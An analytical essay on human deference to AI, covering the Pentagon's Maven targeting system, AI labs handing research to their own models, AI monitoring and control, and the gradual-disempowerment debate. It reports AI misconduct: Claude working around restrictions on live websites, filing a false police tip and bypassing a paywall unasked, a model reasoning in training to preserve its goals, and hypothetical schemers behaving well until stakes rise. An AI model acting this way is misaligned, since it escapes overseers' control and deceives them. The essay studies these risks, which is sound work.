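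Removing the reviewer would not have corrected the database either. A fully autonomous system working from the same entry would have selected the same building, and it might have reported high confidence. Air Force Times describes an Air Force targeting AI that was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, because its developers had trained it on the wrong data. Current systems are far more capable, but even with better reasoning they can still draw a false conclusion from a false record. Hill and Gerras argue persuasively that a hurried approval protects nobody, but they give much less reason to think that civilians would be safer with no approval at all.

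### The three ratchet conditions

The first condition for a ratchet is that each step is justified when taken alone. This is easy to believe for some uses of Maven, such as searching video for hours without tiring or gathering scattered data on one screen, which help decision-makers. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it holds for the campaign as a whole, because the published figures cover targets, not lives. Speed is also a weaker justification for striking a building than for stopping a missile. The cuts to civilian protection do not fit the pattern, since no one defended them as the option expected to result in the fewest deaths. If they contributed to the deaths in Minab, the problem was a bad decision rather than a series of steps that were each justified.

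There is more evidence for the second condition, that each step makes the next one more likely. Stanley reported that the number of users had quadrupled and that daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold. More than 50,000 people now use Maven, and he wants to extend this way of fighting to over three million across the department, in keeping with the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. He thinks the war settled the matter, saying "The question now is not whether it works". This is the mistaken evaluation that Volokh warns about, because the 13,000 strikes are visible and easy to count, while the quality of the reviews is hard to see or measure.

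Resistance has so far done little to slow the growth. More than 120 members of Congress asked in March about the use of AI and the strike on the school. After a dispute over Anthropic's attempt to enforce limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. But the growth may simply mean that officers find Maven useful.

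The third condition, that each step makes reversal harder, is plausible but unproven. Having eight suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but not to work without AI, and in some places the older methods are disappearing. Stanley described a version of Maven for US European Command that replaces the previous shared picture of the battlefield, and AI agents that replace static manuals, including for guidance on the law of armed conflict. If the military expands operations without adding people, it has less reason to train the analysts it would need to go back. It could still go back by striking fewer targets, which would be painful in a desperate war but quite feasible in one like this.

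In the first days of the war, Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Pentagon's response includes portable computing units that can run AI at the front without an outside connection. Central Command could also test whether its analysts can manage without AI, by having a targeting team work for a week with Maven switched off and counting how many targets the team could verify and how many schools it found.

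## AI companies handing research and strategy to their own models

Unlike the officers who rely on Maven, people at AI companies design, train and test the AI they defer to, so they should know better than anyone when not to defer. But they are also handing it part of the work of building the next AI, so a fault they miss in one model could carry over into its successors.

### How much of the work Claude does

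Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the share had passed 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the filing. Anthropic warned in the earlier report that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

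Each handover is easy to defend. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so without Claude nobody would have done it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude did none of the work entirely by itself but was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them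 into categories. The estimates rely on Claude's own assessments, because Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and having various models suggest a next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, as judged by another Claude model that could see how each session had ended. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the result does not mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers in general.

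A few anecdotes from Anthropic employees hint at deskilling. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Nobody has tested Anthropic's engineers for deskilling the way Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing staff and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true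 figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure, which combines many benchmarks, gives 1.9, or 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public has to trust METR's judgment, much as a commander has to trust a military AI's.

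The work that people have to supervise may have grown far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons that a model's abilities depend on both computing power and methods. If computing power grew no faster than before, methods must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because improvements also get harder to find. She calls it very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If she is right, a supervisor now has roughly ten days of research to follow for each day at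 work.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before the company said so. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, which may make later judgments even harder.

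### Greenblatt's case for deferring safely

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that developers will have to defer to their AIs and should prepare to do it well. He focuses mostly on full deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He expects developers to defer on some tasks long before that, while people still check other tasks.

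He argues first that as AI improves, refusing to defer becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible". Past a certain level of ability, he thinks, developers will also lose technical control, meaning their safeguards would fail if the AI tried to defeat them. A developer who still refused to defer might then lose to a less careful rival. An army could likewise argue that refusing to defer might mean losing to an enemy whose AI plans faster than the army's own staff.

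Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. More capable AIs are harder to oversee, and he thinks they are more likely to be schemers, which behave well to hide their own aims. He also doesn't think developers need more capable AIs for speed, since AIs about as capable as top human experts might already work more than 30 times faster than people. If people need months to make the handover safe, it matters little whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times faster.

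Greenblatt's advice conflicts with the case-by-case duty to defer. If a more capable AI system's plan would lead to 90 deaths and a less capable system's plan to 100, the duty favours the more capable system. An army that followed Greenblatt's advice might keep the less capable system because people could still understand and test it, and ten more people would die. He gives a reason to accept such losses, but a commander considering a single battle would see only the ten additional deaths.

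Before deferring, developers would test how the AI behaves, improve it and test it again, without training it merely to pass the tests. The tests would have to predict how well it performs on work that people cannot check. They would also be of little use if the AI were scheming, a problem Greenblatt mostly assumes developers have dealt with separately. He says developers might keep the highest strategic decisions for themselves and take only advice from the AI, but he is not sure this would make the requirements for safe deference much lower. The same doubt applies to a commander who formally makes the decisions but relies on an AI's advice.

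His main hope is what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all these respects while avoiding a catastrophe. The first AI would not have to be perfect, because each generation would correct some of the previous one's faults. The AIs would also stay under the authority of some group of people, which means they would follow the group's orders, be honest with it and let it change their instructions.

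Each step in the basin leads to the next, as in a ratchet, but toward greater safety. People would keep the authority to stop the process, and honest AIs would tell them when to use it. If the first AI were outside the basin, people would keep the same formal authority but might get bad information about when to use it.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works and how easy it is to reach. If there is no basin, developers could defer on other tasks but not on the task of making further deference safe. Staying in the basin also takes effort, and he can imagine this needing anything from almost no extra work to ten times as much work as making the AIs more capable. He guesses that AIs that start out well would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, even with only a month's lead over outside dangers. But he is very uncertain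 how developers could estimate the chance that deferring to a particular AI will go well.

He also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better. But if developers can't buy time, he thinks rushed deference is probably their best option. If time were short enough, deferring could make sense even if they thought the AIs were probably scheming.

That conclusion follows only if the rush is unavoidable. Developers could make the wrong comparison, as Quinn's self-torturer does, if they weigh deference only against losing a race they are helping to run. Anthropic says its figures would probably change if developers coordinated on the pace of AI, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Competition may push a whole society towards deference, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and an agreement among them would give each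 more time. Greenblatt can answer that a developer has to plan for the possibility that they reach no such agreement.

He expects companies to behave badly under this pressure. Full deference sounds frightening, so they may deny it while deferring wherever it makes money. They may also ignore an AI that advises them to slow down. An army could similarly trust its AI's plans of attack but override its advice to wait.

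The right moment to defer may also arrive sooner than people expect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI strategist has advised on 300 decisions in small wars, and none has gone badly wrong. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of decisions gives almost the same bound.

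A failure rate of 1 percent is high if a failure means a catastrophe. In the example of the 50 deferrals, deferring was right only if the chance of triggering the disaster was below 1 in 500. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 decisions without a failure, and someone would have to be able to tell whether each decision was a failure.

The bound also holds only if future decisions resemble past ones. A large war may involve an enemy of equal strength, nuclear weapons and allies who might change sides, and a well-meaning AI strategist could fail because it had never dealt with them. A misaligned one might also have a motive to change its behaviour. It would gain little by deliberately losing a skirmish, and the army would replace it if anyone found out. In a large war it would have more to gain, and the army might no longer have a staff that could take over.

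In the table below, a new strategist is assumed to have an 80 percent chance of being aligned and never failing, a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and failing visibly in one decision out of a hundred, and a 10 percent chance of being misaligned but behaving well until the stakes are high.

| Type of strategist | Chance at the start | Chance of 300 clean decisions | Chance after 300 clean decisions |
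|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80% | 100% | 88% |
| Misaligned, fails visibly | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Misaligned, behaves well in small wars | 10% | 100% | 11% |

A record without visible failures almost rules out a model whose strategic advice fails visibly. But it slightly raises the probability that the model is waiting to act against the company, because such a model would have produced exactly this record.

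Deferring could still be right. Suppose that in the large war an aligned strategist would save 30,000 lives and a patient misaligned one would cost 200,000. Deferring then saves lives on average as long as the chance that the strategist is the patient type is below about 13 percent, so a general who puts it at 11 percent should defer. A general who started with 15 percent for the patient type and 75 percent for the aligned one would now put the chance of the patient type at 17 percent and refuse. Both generals have seen the same 300 successes, but they disagree about how likely AI developers are to produce a patient misaligned system, and more small wars would not settle that disagreement.

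Armies have the same problem with people. They promote officers who did well in small wars, some of whom fail in large ones, and they can't see what an officer is thinking either. But officers differ from one another, and when one turns out to be disloyal, the rest of the army usually does not follow. If every headquarters used copies of one model, all the copies could go wrong at once.

Buyers who choose AIs by their results may make things worse by favouring schemers. Greenblatt points out that a schemer waiting for its chance looks as good to a customer as an honest AI, and possibly better, because it is probably trying to do well on the tests. An army that bought whichever AI strategist had won the most exercises would run the same risk.

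### What developers can detect now

If developers cannot learn an AI's aims from a record, they have to look for them in other ways. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

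In one of these cases, a small Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to a summary on Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also confirmed that Claude got past a paywall, without anyone asking it to, to collect Georgia vote totals for an internal statistics project.

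These incidents look more like Claude pursuing its task too single-mindedly than hiding aims of its own. But the police case took two months to come to light, even though the false tip had reached people outside the company. Bad strategic advice would be even harder to detect, since a battle lost through a deliberately poor plan can look like bad luck.

The same month, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned unprompted during training about how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Such reasoning would also undermine Greenblatt's basin, in which each generation has to let people and other AIs correct it.

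Developers would like to examine a model's aims directly by working out what goes on inside it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

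An army that bought an AI strategist today would therefore get some useful warnings about the AI's aims, but no reliable test of them. Its officers would know less about the model than its developers, who can at least inspect and retrain it.

### Using AI to check AI

Other AI systems could do the checking instead of people. Anthropic already works this way, and has little choice given the volume of work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, made more than a billion decisions in August. A monitoring system checks actions before the agents take them, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 that month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person.

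People see one flagged transcript in 2,000. At ten minutes each, reading all of them would take more than 400 people working full time. Without automated monitors, almost nobody would check these agents.

AI can also find mistakes that good engineers miss. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Allowing only humans to check AI would leave users with failures that an AI reviewer could prevent.

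But AI checking assumes, among other things, that the checker does not share the fault it is looking for. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10 percent still get through. Two Claude models are more likely to share mistakes than models from different companies, which Hill and Blair suggest using for military plans.

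Developers often prefer a weaker model as the checker because they trust it more, so they need to know whether it is capable enough to supervise a stronger model reliably. Anthropic gave that question to a team of Claude agents in April. It scored them by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor working alone and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. This is encouraging, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. AI is also now doing some of the research on whether people can trust one model to check another.

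Using AIs to check other AIs still requires trusting the ones that do the checking. Greenblatt notes that if less powerful, trusted AIs control more powerful ones, nobody is controlling the trusted ones. He also doubts that approaches based mostly on control can work for full deference, because the AIs would be doing crucial work that is extremely hard to check, such as deciding the overall strategy. Monitoring may also have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

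A second AI reviewing an AI military strategist's plans would be most useful for checking factual claims. It could have told the players in the Army War College game that their plan needed resources they did not have. It would have more trouble judging the plan to send tanks into the town. It would have the most trouble noticing that a series of winning plans also made the army more dependent on the strategist, because no single plan would contain an error.

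An army could test its checker by slipping flawed plans in among the real ones and counting how many the checker catches. To write flawed plans that look convincing and know for certain what is wrong with them, the army would need officers who can still plan an operation themselves.

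## The gradual disempowerment argument

If an army lost its human planners, its government could order it to train new ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could also weaken the voters, officials and institutions that such an order would depend on. According to the paper, humans could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power, because institutions would stop needing people.

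### Why institutions have served people

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Most people pay for what they buy with their wages. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work more cheaply, firms would have less reason to employ people, and people without wages would have less influence over what firms produced. Culture also depends on people, since ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas regardless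 of what happened to the people.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can ignore much of their population, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders and may revolt if it mistreats their families. Replacing them with machines would remove that limit.

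Deferring to an AI strategist would not do this by itself, because the commander outside the town still needs soldiers willing to drive the tanks. But fewer officers would work on each plan, so fewer could object to it. An army that had automated both its planning and its weapons would need the consent of very few people.

People can be disempowered without becoming poorer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems make most of the important decisions. In the absolute form, people struggle to get even land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

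### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although a healthy institution might correct a failing one, as when governments regulate companies, the failing one can also influence the healthy one. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar motive, and more money as they replaced more workers.

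Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits heavily and pays every citizen an income. That makes up for the lost wages, but the citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or their taxes. They have little except elections to keep the payments coming. In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that specialists in one field often count on some other institution to solve the problem, although the falling need for people weakens all these institutions at once.

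For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its users want would not be enough to preserve human influence. A company's AI might raise profits, a ministry's AI might cut costs and an army's AI might win battles, all exactly as instructed. None of them would be misaligned, but each would make people a little less necessary, and nobody would have told any of them to keep people influential. A perfect test for hidden aims would protect an army from a scheming AI strategist, but it would not prevent this loss of influence.

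### Deferring because the enemy does

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar loss of control as the result of "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. In their account, people grow more dependent on AI with each step, until they no longer have the skills to take over and switching it off would be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armed forces are under particular pressure to adopt AI, because an army without it would be no match for one that had it. Although Hendrycks and colleagues expect such decisions to add up to a loss of control, they recommend using AI in military command, with care, because they consider it increasingly essential to a country's strength.

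That advice could be right for each country but bad for both. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep their officers in charge of planning or to defer more to AI. If only one defers, it gains an advantage that saves 30,000 of its own people in a future war and leads to 30,000 more deaths on the other side. But each state that defers also creates a risk that its AI will fail badly, perhaps by starting a war over a false alarm, which adds 10,000 expected deaths on each side. If both defer, the advantages cancel out, and the two risks together add 20,000 expected deaths on each side.

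| | B keeps human control | B defers more |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −40,000; B: +20,000 |
| A defers more | A: +20,000; B: −40,000 | A: −20,000; B: −20,000 |

*Expected lives saved (+) or lost (−) on each side, compared with both keeping human control.*

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses 20,000 fewer people if it defers, whatever the other does, so both defer. As a result, each loses 20,000 more people than if neither had deferred.

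Both governments count the long-term risk correctly, and each still does better by deferring, but neither counts the other side's deaths. If A gave B's people the same weight as its own, deferring would always mean a net loss of 20,000 lives, because the military advantage only moves deaths from one country to the other. Few governments weigh lives this way, and one that is defending itself against an aggressor may be right not to.

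A state gains by deferring only while the advantage, 30,000 lives, exceeds the 10,000 it expects to lose through its own AI's failures. If that expected loss rose above 30,000, neither state would defer, even without an agreement. Better evidence of misalignment could therefore slow the race, provided both governments believed it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

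Rivals who expect to face each other for a long time can also enforce an agreement not to defer by threatening to retaliate. Suppose the table describes a single year, each state gives every year 10 percent less weight than the one before, and each will defer permanently once it catches the other cheating. A state then gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for at least seven years. This calculation doesn't hold if a head start is enough to win outright, because the loser can no longer retaliate.

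It also assumes that somebody can detect cheating. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can show whether an officer thought about a plan before approving it. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to dangerous AI partly because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

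Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its enemies keep people in control. In the example, that would be a good bargain for A, because B's restraint saves A 40,000 lives whether or not A also holds back, while A loses only 20,000 by holding back itself. They also propose research into monitoring the computing power that countries use for military AI, which inspectors could at least measure. But an agreement would help less if it came late, because once both states had let their planning staffs go, neither could quickly return to human planning, however much it trusted the other.

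### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Nobody has measured how much influence people have over a whole society, so the argument remains a forecast. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller-scale study of 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic.

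They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not really her own, or acts against her values. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone valued, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over one personal decision after another. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

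The most common kind of severe potential was for distorting a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found signs that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably too low, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

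Among conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents without harm, and a sailor who switches from navigating by the stars to GPS loses a skill but no power. By this standard, the commander who sends in the tanks is not disempowered if she understands her situation and the plan serves her aims. Losing a skill would disempower her only if she needed it to see the situation accurately or to act on her values. Planning is probably such a skill, because she needs it to judge whether a plan serves her aims.

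The study therefore gives little direct support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It rated each conversation separately, so it could not detect a person or an institution gradually losing the ability to manage without AI. The approval ratings are more worrying, because developers use people's preferences to train their models. An army that adjusted its AI strategist according to officers' ratings might likewise make it more agreeable and less useful.

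*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a reason to keep checking such a system after it is deployed. An AI that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its earlier answers affect how soon she stops. A test before deployment might show that no single answer could do much harm, but after a year of good advice the same answer could do far more harm because nobody would check it.

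### When a loss becomes permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they predict effectively irreversible. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's demanding test for that claim, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over decisions does not meet this test. A failure to recover by some date does not prove that disempowerment is permanent unless someone can explain why people would remain unable to recover.

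An army that needed twenty years to train a new generation of colonels would be in great danger for those twenty years, but its loss of human control would not be permanent, because its government could start the training tomorrow. The loss would become permanent if nobody who wanted to start the training had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why that might happen. People have usually regained influence through strikes, protests, votes and soldiers' refusal to fire on crowds, and most of these work because a government needs people. Elections might still work if a government didn't need people, but no country has tried relying on them alone.

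### What critics dispute

People have delegated difficult decisions for centuries. Ministers depend on engineers and epidemiologists, and presidents do not plan battles, yet they remain in charge. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could likewise keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the earlier experts were human, so relying on them never made a society less dependent on people. That difference is real, but it does not imply that courts, elections and competition between suppliers would stop working once the expert was a machine.

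The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. He expects people to own many competing AIs that check one another, and he sees no real argument that AIs would collude against humans, least of all between China and America. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on collusion. In the example of the two states, the AIs never cooperate, and the rivalry between their owners pushes people aside. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, since people who no longer worked could keep some influence by owning the AIs.

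Tom Davidson develops that point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AIs do as they are told, their income goes to their owners, and governments can tax any income the AIs keep. Humans would still hold power, though a few of them would have most of it. Truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of a few countries and companies that they were about to lose control, and those leaders could agree to stop because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to obedient AIs is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

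He also thinks that people could deal with the problem with AI's help as it emerged, and that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and a better adviser could give people more control over what happens to them. An honest AI could tell a general that his staff was losing its skills long before he noticed. This is a serious argument for deference, and it is strongest where people can check that the AI is honest.

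The argument leaves open whom the AI would serve. A defence ministry's AI might serve the ministry's interests rather than those of the minister or the public. If it served the president personally, the country would be closer to a dictatorship. People in charge can also lose their power while keeping their titles, as British monarchs did, though that took a civil war and a revolution as well as gradual change.

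Davidson tries to build a more convincing version of the thesis by imagining AIs that do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned. In his scenario, companies sell people AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, and the few customers who prefer the truth fall behind those who don't. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues found give this scenario a little support.

Davidson's criticism weakens the claim that everyone will lose power much more than the claim that most people will. He finds it more plausible that market competition and cultural change disempower most people while a small elite keeps its position without setting out to seize power. In an army, this would mean that a handful of leaders commanded forces and no longer needed soldiers' consent. Most citizens could not reverse that, even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

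Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the processes that speed up the loss of human control. People who see a change coming form movements, fight over it and sometimes reverse it, and Jedlička thinks those conflicts may begin before the most advanced AI arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of military technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail, so they may well underestimate it. An arms race makes a military technology harder to refuse, though, because one country's decision to adopt it puts pressure on the others to follow.

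Other critics doubt the pace of change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, governments will still need officials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform. A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

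Maven only partly fits that account. The Pentagon took nine years to go from searching drone video to choosing targets on a large scale. But slow organisations are also slow to write rules, and here the use of AI has changed faster than its oversight.

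## The Pentagon's speed-first policy and how to weigh it

The Pentagon's leaders have decided to adopt AI quickly because, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth set out this position in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), which he signed on 9 January 2026.

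Hegseth did not define alignment. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think-tank paper on misalignment in national security, takes him to mean that some AI systems may not pursue their intended objectives. He may instead have meant that some offices have not yet agreed on a plan, since elsewhere the memo uses "aligned" and "aligns" to describe policies that agree with one another. On either reading, the policy leaves people less time to discover that an AI system is misaligned.

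### How the policy works

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's digital and AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman called this "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing procedures (WashingtonExec, 2026).

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Tillipman found no mention of controls to replace the ones the board waives. In a speech launching the strategy, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient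 AI Development*.

The AI office must measure how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them and what they contribute to the mission. Officials will decide which systems to fund and which to retire mainly by use and contribution to the mission. A planning staff that works without AI scores zero for AI use, which puts it in the same position as the Ithaca railway, whose owners judged it by ticket sales.

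One instruction directly affects fallback capacity. It sends exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" to the Pentagon's cost-assessment office for a possible change in funding. Exercises that keep staffs practiced at working without AI may survive the review, but someone will have to defend them.

The policy is succeeding by its own measure. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said 1.5 million of its people were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December. That is about 43 percent of the workforce. Michael's example of the benefit was a report to Congress that takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. Rogelberg writes that it is still unclear whether the work is good. Drafting reports is also very different from planning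 battles, but one of the strategy's seven lead projects is meant to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to prioritizing adoption. But NSPM-11 is more balanced than Hegseth's memo. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial AI, assurance and accountability. Trump ordered standard methods for testing AI, plans for a test range, and research into keeping AI controllable.

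He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Controlling an AI strategist in this sense requires officers who can recognise a bad plan and replace it with a better one. But the training Trump ordered covers using AI and knowing its limits, and the public text doesn't require the armed forces to keep people who can manage without it. The term "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from failures, appears only in the definitions, though a classified annex may deal with it.

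Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing.

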